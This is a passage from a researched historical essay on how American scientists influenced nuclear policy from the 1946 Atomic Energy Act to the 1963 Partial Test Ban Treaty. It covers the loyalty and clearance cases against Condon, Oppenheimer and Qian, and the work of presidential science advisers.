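| Treaties | Override the law | The same |

The scientists won the civilian commission but lost most of the argument over secrecy. The final Act omitted the December bill's section promising free circulation of basic science, according to Y-12's *United States Atomic Energy Commission formed*. The Act's maximum penalty was heavier than the one in the May–Johnson bill the scientists had defeated, although its fines were much lower. It also barred the commission from sharing information on industrial uses with other countries until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards worked.

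The scientists had accepted the government monopoly as a way to keep industrial firms from controlling the field, but it weakened their own leverage. The Act made the commission the owner of all fissionable material and of any plant that could make enough for a bomb, so a weapons scientist who fell out with the commission could not take the same skills to a competitor. The FBI also had to report on the "character, associations, and loyalty" of anyone new who was to see secret data, which allowed the commission to refuse access to people it did not trust. Physicists' best outside option was still to return to university research.

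Civilian control also proved less independent than some campaigners had hoped. In 1948 Louis Ridenour, a physicist who had campaigned for the McMahon bill, wrote an angry letter to the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal. Ridenour complained that the commission was reluctant to do anything that might upset the armed forces or the most conservative members of Congress (Hewlett and Duncan, *Atomic Shield*).

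### The failure of international control

Most of the movement cared more about international control than about who ran the American programme. Its campaign for international control had an unusually good start. In January 1946 the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, with a board of advisers under Lilienthal. Oppenheimer, the board's chief scientist, began by giving his colleagues a two-day course in nuclear physics.

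In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report, the advisers rejected a system that relied on inspection alone, because it would need a very large number of inspectors and few good scientists would want a job policing and auditing. They proposed that an international authority run the dangerous activities itself. A country that started its own uranium plant would then be breaking the rules, and nobody would need to prove what the plant was for.

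Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch added a rule that no country could veto punishments for violators. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on atomic weapons first, while the United States would give up its bombs only after controls were in place. By the spring of 1948 the talks were deadlocked.

Stalin had his own bomb project under way and might have refused any plan that let foreigners control it, though some critics blame Baruch's terms for the failure of international control. Either way, the movement could not pressure him with letters and lectures as it could an American senator who faced an election. The Soviet government also did not need American physicists because, as Franck and colleagues had warned, it had capable ones of its own.

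### How much the scientists caused

The decision to hold a second day of hearings is the easiest to trace to the scientists. May supported the bill and had already closed the hearings, so he had little reason of his own to reopen them. The rewording of Vandenberg's amendment is also clearly traceable to them, since Hogness negotiated it himself, although he needed a general's support. The committee's softening of the May–Johnson bill can probably be traced to them too. TIME's contemporary report *The Guilty Men* describes the committee as "flooded with scientists' protests" when it began its revisions.

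Truman's change of mind is harder to explain. Snyder's analysis repeated some of the scientists' arguments, but he was a senior official advising a president who may have preferred civilian control anyway. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* notes that under Truman the commission kept almost all of the stockpile out of military hands, for fear that the armed forces would use it too soon. Yet Truman had endorsed the May–Johnson bill in October, so even if he already preferred civilian control, someone had to convince him that the bill threatened it. The scientists had been making that case for weeks.

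Rivalry in the Senate also helped the scientists. *The May-Johnson Bill*, a chapter from a short history of the Manhattan Project, attributes the bill's delay to the scientists' opposition and to a parliamentary manoeuvre by Vandenberg, who wanted a joint committee of both chambers to handle the subject. His attempt failed, and McMahon got a Senate committee with himself as chair. The delay was valuable to the scientists because the War Department had hoped to pass its bill before opponents could organise. But Vandenberg, who had helped cause the delay, later tried to give the military a larger role.

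In the autumn of 1945, many Americans were afraid of another war, and this fear helped the scientists' campaign. In February 1946, public fear of spies hurt it. The scientists had not changed their arguments, which suggests that their success depended heavily on a public mood they could not control.

In the last stages of the campaign, politicians settled important questions largely among themselves. Newman and Miller describe the fight over patents as the bitterest of all in *Patents and Atomic Energy*. Senator Eugene Millikin spent 90 minutes defending the Senate's restrictive version in the final negotiations, according to the Atomic Insights blog post *How did an oil shale investor hamstring his atomic energy competition*, which draws on Miller's recollections.

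Historians disagree about how much credit the scientists deserve. Garisto credits the physicists with shaping the next half-century of science in government, and quotes Donald Strickland's 1968 judgement that the campaign was "the first large confrontation of scientists and politicians in American history". The National WWII Museum also thinks they succeeded in their broader mission. By contrast, *The McMahon Bill*, from the same short history as the chapter on May–Johnson, explains the Act through the actions of Truman, Vandenberg, McMahon and Groves, and does not mention the scientists' lobbying. *The President and the Bomb* gives the scientists partial credit, saying that they pushed the argument that defeated the May–Johnson bill but that late changes to the McMahon bill thwarted some of their aims.

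The main histories have their own biases. Smith was married to a Los Alamos metallurgist, and Drueding finds her too uncritical of the movement. Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson used classified files for their official history, but *Hewlett and Anderson 1962*, from The President and the Bomb, warns that commission officials could modify the text.

The in-between position seems the most convincing. The scientists probably prevented a quick vote and forced a long public argument, which gave the May–Johnson bill's other opponents time to act. They had much less influence over the terms of the final law.

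### Threats to stop work, and the departures from Los Alamos

The physicists' influence came mainly from expert authority and public campaigning. They achieved more after the war than while the government was waiting for its bomb. This is only moderate evidence against scarcity as the source of their power, because wartime secrecy had kept them from speaking to Congress or the public, and no group of them had tried refusing to work.

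A few scientists came close to making threats in the autumn of 1945. In early September, seventeen Chicago scientists spoke out about the bomb. Their spokesman, Samuel Allison, had helped to direct the first test. *Scientists Horrified*, a press report from the time, quotes his regret that the government had not demonstrated the bomb on an unoccupied island.

Allison also warned that physicists would turn to studying the colours of butterfly wings if military secrecy continued, which gave TIME's *Butterflies for Bombs?* its headline. During the fight over the May–Johnson bill, TIME reported that some scientists talked of breaking the Army's security rules "to force a showdown". That would have been a threat to disclose secrets rather than to withhold work. Neither idea became an organised refusal with demands attached.

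In Congress, scientists spoke of people leaving or avoiding the field only as a prediction, not as a threat. Szilard and Anderson testified that the May–Johnson bill would keep young scientists out of the field. Oppenheimer cited a similar worry but supported the bill, arguing that Congress should pass it quickly so that physicists could get back to work.

Meanwhile, scientists were leaving Los Alamos in large numbers. Weapons work "languished" until the summer of 1946, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Postwar World*. Reactor trouble cut plutonium production in March 1946, but according to the U.S. Department of Energy, this perhaps mattered less than it otherwise would have because Los Alamos already had so many problems, including the loss of experienced weapons staff.

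These departures hurt the weapons programme, but they were not a protest. Y-12's *Nuclear testing continues* explains that many of the younger men wanted to finish their degrees and many scientists had only been on loan from universities. Others left because of living conditions, especially after the town's water pipes froze for weeks in February 1946. The government had nobody to bargain with, because people who leave for such reasons do not offer to come back in exchange for a better law.

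Norris Bradbury, who had succeeded Oppenheimer as director, treated the problem as one of staffing. He wrote worried letters to Groves and drew up a plan for the laboratory's future. *Los Alamos* recounts that in May 1946 he announced that in September the laboratory would stop paying for departing employees' trips home. That summer the laboratory still supported two bomb tests in the Pacific, although much of its experienced staff had left.

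## Personnel-security records: how the US government disciplined weapons scientists

The secrecy rules in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government a new hold over weapons scientists. From 1947 nobody could work on weapons without a clearance from the Atomic Energy Commission, which could also revoke it. A physicist who lost his clearance, however able, could not read the laboratories' reports or discuss current designs with former colleagues.

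### How clearance worked

The FBI investigated applicants, and the Atomic Energy Commission decided who could see "restricted data", the Atomic Energy Act's term for nuclear secrets. All federal employees also came under a loyalty programme, which Truman set up by executive order in 1947 and Eisenhower replaced in 1953. *An Administrative History of Personnel Security Programs in the Atomic Energy Commission* (Wulf, 1976), written by a Commission security officer, sets out the successive rules.

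| Rule | Whom it covered | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act, 1946 | Anyone who was to see restricted data | The Commission weighs the person's "character, associations, and loyalty" |
| Executive Order 9835, March 1947 | Federal civilian employees | Dismiss if "reasonable grounds exist for belief that the person involved is disloyal" |
| Amendment, April 1951 | The same | Dismiss if there is "reasonable doubt" about loyalty |
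| Executive Order 10450, April 1953 | The same, until the Supreme Court limited it to sensitive posts in 1956 | Employ only if "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security" |

Each change made it easier to remove someone. In 1947 a board had to conclude that an employee was disloyal before the government could dismiss them. By 1953 an employee could stay only if an official was willing to vouch that employing them was safe. Harry Cain, a former senator on the government's Subversive Activities Control Board, complained in a 1955 speech that employees now had to prove that the national interest required keeping them. "Who among us could do that?" he asked, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security Program Under Attack* (1955).

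A basic check under the 1947 order covered the files of the FBI, military intelligence, the local police and the House Committee on Un-American Activities (HUAC), which hunted for Communists. Investigators also contacted schools, former employers and referees. If they found anything that cast doubt on a person's loyalty, they began a full field investigation. Because every check included HUAC's files, an accusation the committee had once made could come up again in every later review.

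Derogatory information ranged from spying to "sympathetic association" with any group the Attorney General had listed as subversive. The 1953 order added heavy drinking, drug addiction, some mental illnesses, "sexual perversion" (which officials used against gay employees) and anything that might expose a person to pressure. In October 1953 Eisenhower added refusing to answer a congressional committee's questions on grounds of self-incrimination.

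### What the accused could see and answer

An accused scientist usually received written charges and could bring a lawyer to a hearing, but the hearing did not always keep to the charges. Much of the physicist Robert Vought's 1948 clearance hearing was about a 1945 seminar series that the charges did not mention, according to the notes to *A State of Rumor* (Wang 2016). Vought had already taken a job outside the Commission's control. In February 1949 the Commission's security director wrote to him that employing him on classified work would not have endangered the country. In later years the Commission would have considered the matter closed once someone in Vought's position took other work, and would not have given him a hearing.

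The accused often could not find out who had informed on them. John Peters, a Yale medical professor, advised the Public Health Service a few times a year on unclassified research grants. A loyalty board cleared him in 1949 but reopened his case in 1951, and he denied under oath that he had ever been a Communist. No witness testified against him, and the board did not know the names of all the informants. It cleared him again, but a higher board reviewed the case, found reasonable doubt on the same material, and had him dismissed in 1953. The Supreme Court ruled for Peters in 1955, on the narrow ground that the higher board had no power to reopen cases.

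In 1959 the Supreme Court ruled in favour of William Greene, an engineer who had lost his clearance without being able to question his accusers. It held that neither Congress nor the president had explicitly authorised such a procedure. Wulf recounts that the Atomic Energy Commission then became the first agency to let people confront their accusers, with a few exceptions. By then the main cases against the Manhattan Project's scientists were over.

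### How many people the programmes affected

The best totals cover the whole civil service. Between 1947 and 1953, investigators referred 26,236 people to loyalty boards, and the government removed or refused to hire 560 of them on loyalty grounds. Another 6,828 withdrew their job applications before a decision. Some of them probably just found other work, but the programme clearly kept out more than 560 people.

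The figures for the Eisenhower years are less reliable. The Civil Service Commission counted 8,008 "risk" separations between May 1953 and September 1954. Senator Mike Monroney objected that the total included people with accusations in their files, whatever their reason for leaving. The Washington Post mocked the figure as meaningless.

No comparable total exists for weapons scientists. In *"Atomic Secrets," Physicists, and the Cold War*, Kaiser (2007) counts more than a dozen cases against theoretical physicists between 1948 and 1954 and finds that they were the scientists most often targeted. All of these physicists had some connection to Oppenheimer. Most files stayed confidential, and the government published its reasons only in notorious cases. Historians therefore know most about famous men, who had better lawyers and more powerful friends than junior scientists did.

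### Jobs, passports and grants

Scientists who lost a clearance could also lose work that had nothing to do with weapons. *Oppenheimer–Condon–Peters* (2025), from the American Institute of Physics, describes how Frank Oppenheimer and several of his brother Robert's former students, including David Bohm and Rossi Lomanitz, lost their jobs in physics and struggled to find others. Not all of them had lost a clearance. For some, a summons from the House Un-American Activities Committee was enough to alarm a university.

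The State Department could also refuse permission to travel. Bernard Peters, another former student of Oppenheimer's (and no relation to the Yale professor), kept his post at the University of Rochester and was promoted. But he needed to travel abroad for his cosmic-ray research, and the department made this difficult. In 1951 he moved to an institute in India.

Research grants gave officials influence over scientists who had never wanted a clearance. In December 1954 the directors of the American Association for the Advancement of Science protested that agencies were judging people on unclassified research by standards meant for highly secret work. The association's council urged all agencies to copy the National Science Foundation, which refused grants only to avowed Communists and people a court had found to be Communists or guilty of serious crimes against national security. Such screening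 continued well beyond the McCarthy years. In 1969 scientists learned that the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare had been keeping people off advisory panels for joining civil rights or anti-war protests.

### Edward Condon

Edward Condon, an adviser to the Senate's atomic energy committee, had helped draft the McMahon bill for civilian control of atomic energy. On 1 March 1948, when he was director of the National Bureau of Standards, the House Un-American Activities Committee called him "one of the weakest links in our atomic security". The committee's chairman, J. Parnell Thomas, had bitterly opposed civilian control. Wang (2001), in *Edward Condon and the Cold War Politics of Loyalty*, finds that the committee never accused Condon of a specific improper act. It cited his contacts with foreigners and left-wing acquaintances, his support for scientific exchange with the Soviet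 Union, and his "pending" clearance, which was pending only because the Atomic Energy Commission had a backlog.

The committee also quoted an FBI letter saying that Condon had been in contact with an alleged spy, but left out the next sentence, which said there was no evidence that the contacts involved spying. Condon said in private that such a charge was hard to answer. He compared it to being called one of the ugliest men in town, which a man can answer only by arguing that he is quite pretty, whereas "if you say I've got a wart on my nose, I can deny it."

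The main scientific societies defended Condon, and about 150 scientists, including nine Nobel laureates, endorsed a dinner in his honour. Truman refused the House's demand for Condon's loyalty file and appeared on stage with him that September. The Commission granted him clearance and said it had no doubts about his loyalty. Thomas soon went to prison for payroll fraud.

But nothing prevented the accusations from starting again. In 1951 another committee member revived them just as the Commerce Department had to re-examine Condon's loyalty under the amended order. Condon left that August for a well-paid job at Corning Glass Works. In 1954 he applied for clearance to work on a Navy contract and got it. Two days after the Washington Post reported this, the Secretary of the Navy suspended the clearance. Vice President Richard Nixon, then campaigning in the West, claimed credit, though the Secretary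 denied that Nixon had spoken to him about it.

Four boards had now cleared Condon. He resigned from Corning in December, unwilling to go through "a potentially indefinite series of reviews and re-reviews". New York University offered him a post and then withdrew the offer, amid rumours that the university would lose federal money. He found a permanent job in 1956 at Washington University in St Louis, where Arthur Compton, the wartime head of the Chicago project, had been chancellor until 1953.

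Condon's career survived, and Wang points out that he was never out of work for long. But few scientists could have called on a president and nine Nobel laureates for support, and even Condon gave up two jobs although no board had ruled against him. Officials who wanted him gone did not need to prove anything, because they could keep reopening his case with little consequence for themselves.

### The hydrogen bomb decision

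After the Soviet atomic test of August 1949, some American scientists and officials wanted to respond with a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful than an atomic bomb. The Commission asked for advice from its General Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts that Oppenheimer chaired, which met from 28 to 30 October. All eight members present opposed an all-out effort to build the weapon. Nobody yet knew how to make one work, and trying would use reactor capacity that could produce plutonium for atomic bombs. Six members wrote that the United States should never build it, because it could wipe out whole populations. The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, also condemned it on ethical grounds and wanted the president to invite other countries to join in renouncing it.

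Commissioner Lewis Strauss, Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence campaigned privately against the report, according to *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, an online account of the case. On 31 January 1950, Truman announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue.

The committee's members had plenty of authority but almost no leverage. As part-time advisers, they could refuse to recommend a weapon but could not stop Los Alamos from working on it. Although they were nearly unanimous, their authority was not enough to persuade Truman. Teller and Lawrence were eminent too, and with physicists on both sides, he could reject the committee's advice without going against scientists as a whole. The case fits well with Haas's observation that politics settles the matter when experts split into camps.

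The United States tested a hydrogen device in November 1952, less than three years after Truman's announcement. The programme needed a workable design, which Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found in early 1951. It is harder to say how much depended on each of them. Hewlett and Duncan studied the classified evidence for their official history but could not publish enough of it to support their conclusions, and admitted they had not given either man proper credit.

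### The Oppenheimer hearing

Oppenheimer left the advisory committee in 1952 but kept a consultant's contract and his clearance. He had made enemies in the Air Force. In 1951 he contributed to Project Vista, a study that recommended defending Western Europe with many small atomic weapons instead of relying on the largest bombs and the long-range aircraft to carry them.

In November 1953 William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. Eisenhower ordered officials to cut off Oppenheimer's access to secrets while they investigated. In December Kenneth Nichols, the general manager of the Atomic Energy Commission, sent Oppenheimer a list of allegations. Nichols had handled Szilard's petition in 1945 as Groves's deputy. Most of the allegations concerned Communist friends and causes from the 1930s and early 1940s, which the government had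 known about for years, but one concerned his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

A three-man board under Gordon Gray, a former Secretary of the Army, heard Oppenheimer's case from 12 April to 6 May 1954. Its members had read FBI files that Oppenheimer's lawyers could not see, and the FBI had been listening to his conversations with those lawyers. In 1949 Oppenheimer had disparaged Bernard Peters to HUAC, then partly retracted his remarks after friends, including Condon, protested. The board cited Condon's angry letter as a sign that people could coerce Oppenheimer. Oppenheimer replied that gentler letters from other colleagues had moved him more.

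The board found Oppenheimer loyal and discreet with secrets but recommended, by two votes to one, against restoring his clearance. The Commission agreed by four to one on 28 June. Strauss, by then its chairman, wrote the majority opinion with Eugene Zuckert and Joseph Campbell. They cited Oppenheimer's defects of character and continuing associations with Communists. In particular, he had lied to security officers in 1943 about an approach from his friend Haakon Chevalier, who had told him of a way to pass information to the Soviet consulate. They pointed out that disloyalty was only one possible reason to exclude someone under the 1946 Act (Atomic Energy Commission, 1954).

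Murray voted with the majority but gave different reasons in *Decision and Opinions of the United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1954). He was the only commissioner to call Oppenheimer disloyal, because he thought loyalty included obeying the security rules. Henry Smyth, the only scientist on the Commission, dissented, finding no sign that Oppenheimer had ever given away a secret.

The majority denied punishing Oppenheimer for his advice on the hydrogen bomb. Wulf nonetheless treats the case as a dispute over military policy that his opponents fought through a security hearing. Strauss's role is a good reason to agree with her. He had lobbied against the 1949 report and then sat in judgment on Oppenheimer, who had led the committee that wrote it. But Oppenheimer did lie about Chevalier, and a strict official with no view on the hydrogen bomb might have voted the same way.

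Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm, whose department had inherited the Commission's records and duties, vacated the decision on 16 December 2022. She concluded that the Commission had broken its own rules and treated Oppenheimer unfairly. He had died in 1967, so the order corrected the record but could not restore his influence.

### Qian Xuesen

Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket engineer at the California Institute of Technology, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In 1945 he went to Germany for the US Army Air Forces to question captured rocket engineers. In June 1950 the military withdrew his clearance because the FBI believed he had belonged to the Communist Party in the late 1930s, which he denied.

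He decided to return to China. Customs officers seized his papers, and immigration officers held him for about two weeks. The government then ordered his deportation as a Communist, but also forbade him to leave the country in case he helped China. He spent the next five years at the institute doing unclassified work while his knowledge of American rockets went out of date. In 1955 the United States let him go, during talks in which China released captured American airmen.

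From 1956 Qian led much of China's missile programme, which fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead in 1966. Dan Kimball, a former Secretary of the Navy who had known Qian, called the US government's treatment of him the stupidest thing the country had ever done.

Qian deserves only part of the credit for China's missiles. The Soviet Union supplied missiles and advisers until 1960, China had other foreign-trained engineers, and its leaders would have wanted such weapons without him. He probably saved them time and helped them train people and organise the work. The American rocket programme carried on well enough without him.

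In the earlier section's bargaining model, an employer loses only what the departing researcher would have contributed, but a state may also have to worry about what a rival gains. A person who is easy to replace at home may be very valuable to a country with few experts. Qian's potential value to a rival gave him little leverage in practice, because the government could stop him from leaving.

### What made dismissal cheap

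The clearance system gave the government control over a weapons scientist's expertise. The government's monopoly already kept him from taking his skills to a competitor. Without clearance he could not use them for the government either, and his knowledge became outdated as others ran new tests. In the bargaining model, the government could remove a scientist from the pool without his consent. This also weakened his threat to leave, because the government could end the relationship first.

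Access to classified information mattered to a scientist's authority as well as to his leverage. Oppenheimer's contract was due to expire on 30 June 1954, two days after the vote, so the Commission could have let it lapse. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* gives Zuckert's explanation of why that would not have been enough. Scientists could keep consulting Oppenheimer as long as he held a clearance, and Los Alamos sent him detailed reports of its progress. The Commission wanted to end his part in those conversations as well as his employment.

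By 1954 the government could do without Oppenheimer. It had a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in California and a generation of designers trained since the war. Six weeks before his hearing opened, it had tested its most powerful hydrogen bomb yet. In an opinion published by the Atomic Energy Commission, Campbell approvingly quoted an earlier finding that Oppenheimer was "far from being indispensable".

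Officials had judged much the same facts about Oppenheimer differently when they needed him more. Groves had cleared him in 1943 despite his Communist associations. At the 1954 hearing, Groves testified that he did not regret that decision, but that under his reading of the law he would not clear Oppenheimer now. The journalists Joseph and Stewart Alsop pointed out that Strauss had voted to clear Oppenheimer in 1947, when Strauss already knew most of what he knew in 1954.

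In the meantime, the rules had become stricter, anti-communism had grown stronger, and Oppenheimer had opposed the hydrogen bomb. His declining usefulness probably better explains why the government could act against him than why it wanted to.

Physics Today's *John Wheeler's H-bomb blues* reconstructs how the physicist John Wheeler lost a secret document about the hydrogen bomb on a train in January 1953. This was a much more direct breach of security than anything the Commission proved against Condon, yet Wheeler received only a reprimand. He was leading hydrogen bomb calculations at Princeton, so the government had reason to keep him. But he also supported the weapon, and it is unclear from this case whether his skills or his opinions protected him.

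### Real spies and angry colleagues

Defenders of the system could point to real espionage, and the government would have been reckless not to check who had access to its weapons secrets. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb. British police arrested him two days after Truman's announcement on the hydrogen bomb. A historian interviewed by the Nuclear Museum thinks the Soviets probably first learned of Western bomb projects from Britain, where John Cairncross was an important source.

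The Fuchs case justifies having a security system more than it justifies how the United States used its own. British officials had vouched for Fuchs, and American codebreakers, not a loyalty board, exposed him by reading old Soviet cables. Truman's loyalty order and HUAC's first investigation of the scientists' movement at Oak Ridge came years before Fuchs's arrest, though after the Canadian spy scare of 1946. Nobody showed that Condon, Oppenheimer or Qian had passed on a secret. The fear of spies was reasonable, but it also gave officials a respectable way to remove people whose politics they disliked.

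A second objection is that the Oppenheimer decision hurt the government too, by angering scientists it still needed. The Federation of American Scientists, which proposed reforms to the Commission that July, said the decision sent "shock waves through the scientific community". The Commission made matters worse by publishing the transcript of the private hearing, for which three members of Congress's atomic energy committee criticised it. Many physicists shunned Teller for years for testifying against Oppenheimer.

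Yet their anger did not lead to a strike, and weapons work continued at both laboratories. Physicists at Los Alamos sent proposals for reforming the security system to a senator, and other scientists kept advising Eisenhower. In January 1955, after meeting the heads of the Commission's laboratories, Strauss reported that they thought the clearance procedures worked very well overall and needed only minor improvements. Strauss had good reason to describe the meeting that way, but if the directors had been losing staff they could not replace, they would probably have pressed him for bigger changes.

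### What the case files leave out

Security files record people who got into trouble but contain very little about scientists who avoided it by keeping quiet, leaving an organisation or choosing a different field. This self-censorship may have been the system's largest effect, because officials needed to discipline only a few well-known people to warn everyone else.

Some traces of scientists' caution survive in the famous cases. According to The New York Review of Books, Oppenheimer enjoyed being close to power and was careful not to risk that closeness. He declined to contest attacks on other scientists' political reliability. Condon believed Oppenheimer had become "kind of a frightened man" because he had seen what happened to Condon and to his own students. In 1949 Condon asked his wife to hide a letter about Oppenheimer in case the FBI searched their house.

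These two cases involve prominent men and do not show how many others held back. Comparing how often physicists spoke out before and after 1947 would not show this either. Some probably fell silent because the Soviet bomb and the Korean War had changed their minds about American weapons, and others because they were tired of politics and wanted to get back to physics.

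## Presidential science advice, 1957–1973

Some scientists kept their clearances and continued to advise the government. From late 1957, a small group of them had regular access to the president. Like the advisory committee that opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949, they had expert authority but almost no leverage.

Truman had created a Science Advisory Committee in 1951, but he put it inside the Office of Defense Mobilization, a planning agency, and the committee's members rarely saw him. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), members in the mid-1950s included Rabi, Norris Bradbury of Los Alamos and Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work on the wartime bomb. Physics Today's *Eisenhower, scientists, and Sputnik* notes that Rabi was chairman when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957.

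Sputnik alarmed the American public, and Eisenhower wanted scientists he could consult directly. In November he appointed James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as his full-time science adviser. Eisenhower then moved the committee to the White House, where it became the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC), according to the Eisenhower Library's *Office of Special Assistant for Science and Technology*.

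### Access without formal power

PSAC began with fewer than 20 members. Most were physicists, chemists or engineers who kept their jobs at universities or industrial laboratories and came to Washington for a day or two each month. They had security clearances, recruited panels of specialists to study particular questions, and gave advice in confidence. They could not fund a programme, cancel a weapon or give orders to the Pentagon.

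Killian could take their findings straight to the president, and he spoke at meetings of the National Security Council. On 25 February 1958, for example, he and Strauss met Eisenhower to discuss high-altitude nuclear explosions, according to a list of documents from the State Department's Office of the Historian.

PSAC as a body did not oppose nuclear weapons. In a memorandum on its own major actions, the President's Science Advisory Committee (1959) listed Argus first. Argus was the physicist Nicholas Christofilos's idea of using a nuclear explosion to trap electrons in the Earth's magnetic field for military purposes. The committee suggested a study, 25 scientists worked on it in February 1958, and the United States tested the idea over the South Atlantic later that year.

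PSAC's members doubted that new machines would solve political problems, an attitude the historian Zuoyue Wang calls technological scepticism. One of his examples is the nuclear-powered bomber, which cost $1 billion and which they considered impractical.

### The case for testing, 1957

By 1957 many people wanted the nuclear powers to stop testing weapons. In 1954 fallout from an American test had reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and probably contributed to one crewman's death. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) counts 231 atmospheric tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958.

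Eisenhower was interested in halting nuclear tests, partly because he thought it would improve his country's image. But Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, fervently supported testing, and Eisenhower was reluctant to overrule him.

On 24 June 1957 Strauss brought Teller, Lawrence and Mark Mills, head of Livermore's theoretical division, to the White House. Time reported that they spoke with the president for 45 minutes. They told him that with more tests they could build "clean" hydrogen bombs that produced almost no fallout. They argued that if the United States stopped testing, it would have to fight any future war with weapons that killed far more civilians than necessary.

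They made this case while American diplomats in London were proposing a temporary suspension of tests, as the Federation of American Scientists pointed out in its newsletter. Two days later Eisenhower told reporters to expect "an absolutely clean bomb" within a few years. According to Herken's *Notes for Chapter Nineteen* of Brotherhood of the Bomb, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles was sceptical and wrote to Eisenhower urging him not to change his position on a test ban.

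The promise was exaggerated, because a hydrogen bomb of the kind Livermore designed needs a fission explosion to set it off, which always leaves some radioactive debris. Eisenhower nonetheless announced in July that he would invite foreign observers to a test that would demonstrate reduced fallout. In August, Strauss wrote in *Memorandum for Files of Lewis L. Strauss* (1957) that the president had not wanted to decide on the next series of tests without hearing his view.

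Strauss therefore had the advantage of both running the agency that made the weapons and choosing which scientists the president heard from about whether to keep testing them. Dulles could describe the diplomatic harm from testing, but he had no physicists of his own to question the technical case for it.

### PSAC's counter-analysis, 1958

In January 1958 the National Security Council asked for a technical study of a halt to nuclear testing. Bethe chaired the working group, whose members came from the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC), the Atomic Energy Commission, the Defense Department and the Central Intelligence Agency. Killian listed the study's three questions in *Transmittal of Report* (PSAC, 1958): what the United States would lose from a halt, what the Soviet Union would lose, and whether anyone could monitor it.

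The group reported on 28 March that monitoring was feasible but made no recommendation. Its members could not agree whether a halt would help or hurt the United States militarily. The group also concluded that the condition of the weapons laboratories would depend on how long a halt lasted and whether their staff believed it was permanent. The Office of the Historian has published the group's conclusions.

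PSAC then met in Puerto Rico from 8 to 10 April and went further than Bethe's group. It concluded that a test halt would benefit the United States overall, because the country was ahead in warhead design and more tests would help the Soviet Union catch up.

Killian put this argument to Dulles and four outside disarmament advisers on 26 April, with Strauss and the deputy defence secretary, Donald Quarles, also present. Strauss and Quarles accepted that the United States would be ahead after its next test series, according to notes in the Office of the Historian collection. In a State Department (1958) memorandum four days later, Dulles called Killian's case persuasive. He thought the loss of goodwill from testing outweighed the slight military gains.

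PSAC's advice supported doubts Eisenhower already had. That April he told Killian that Teller, Lawrence and Mills had never fully convinced him that testing must continue. PSAC gave him eminent scientists who could defend the opposite view in technical terms.

Scientists were as divided over fallout and detection in 1958 as they had been over the hydrogen bomb in 1949. Time's *The Atom* described them as "at one another's throats." But Eisenhower, unlike Truman, already had political reasons to choose restraint.

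### The Geneva experts and the moratorium

The Soviet Union announced at the end of March 1958 that it was stopping its nuclear tests. In *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R* (Eisenhower, 1958), the president complained that the Soviet Union had just finished an unusually intense series of tests. But the announcement put him under pressure to respond, and the two sides agreed to let scientists examine how to verify a ban.

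The Conference of Experts met in Geneva that summer. Lawrence was one of the American delegates, along with two PSAC members, James Fisk and Robert Bacher. The experts compared four ways of detecting an explosion: sampling the air for debris, listening for sound waves, measuring tremors in the ground, and picking up electromagnetic signals. As Burr and Montford recount, the experts concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton, the equivalent of 1,000 tonnes of TNT, and 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. The Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kilotons.

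They finished their report on 21 August. The next day Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same, and all three governments stopped that autumn. He had wanted a halt for some time, and the Soviet announcement had made refusal embarrassing, so the report probably did more to remove an obstacle than to motivate him. It still mattered, because the strongest objection to a ban had been that nobody could detect cheating.

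But the experts had left open who would staff the posts and who would decide when inspectors could visit the site of a suspicious tremor. Because the case rested on detection, opponents could also attack it by arguing that tests might go undetected. Data from American underground tests in October 1958 suggested that explosions were much harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva experts had thought. Burr and Montford say that this conclusion turned out to be wrong, but it weakened the case in the meantime. Critics also worked out ways to hide a test, such as setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock.

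PSAC's allies responded with more research. A panel suggested better detection equipment, and in 1960 Eisenhower's advisers discussed Project Vela, a programme to study underground explosions. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower* lists George Kistiakowsky, a chemist who had replaced Killian as science adviser, among those present. By then conservative senators were demanding an inspection system with no gaps, which research could not deliver.

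### The treaty of 1963

In the spring of 1960 the negotiators came close to a deal that would have banned all but small underground tests. It collapsed after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane that May. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks.

Kennedy and his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, still wanted a ban on all tests. The main dispute was over how many inspections each side would allow on its territory every year. American officials began with 20 and came down to between 8 and 10, and Kennedy was willing to consider 5 or 6. Khrushchev suggested that he might accept 2 or 3. He later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

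If Khrushchev was worried about what inspectors might see, the scientists could not have closed the gap with better seismology.

The three governments settled for the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 5 August 1963. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where detection was easiest and no inspectors were needed, but allowed underground tests. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, accepted it on conditions that included further testing. Teller campaigned against it, but the Senate approved it by 80 to 19.

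The treaty succeeded as a public health measure, because the two superpowers stopped spreading fallout through the atmosphere. It did much less for arms control, because underground testing became routine and the weapons laboratories kept designing new warheads.

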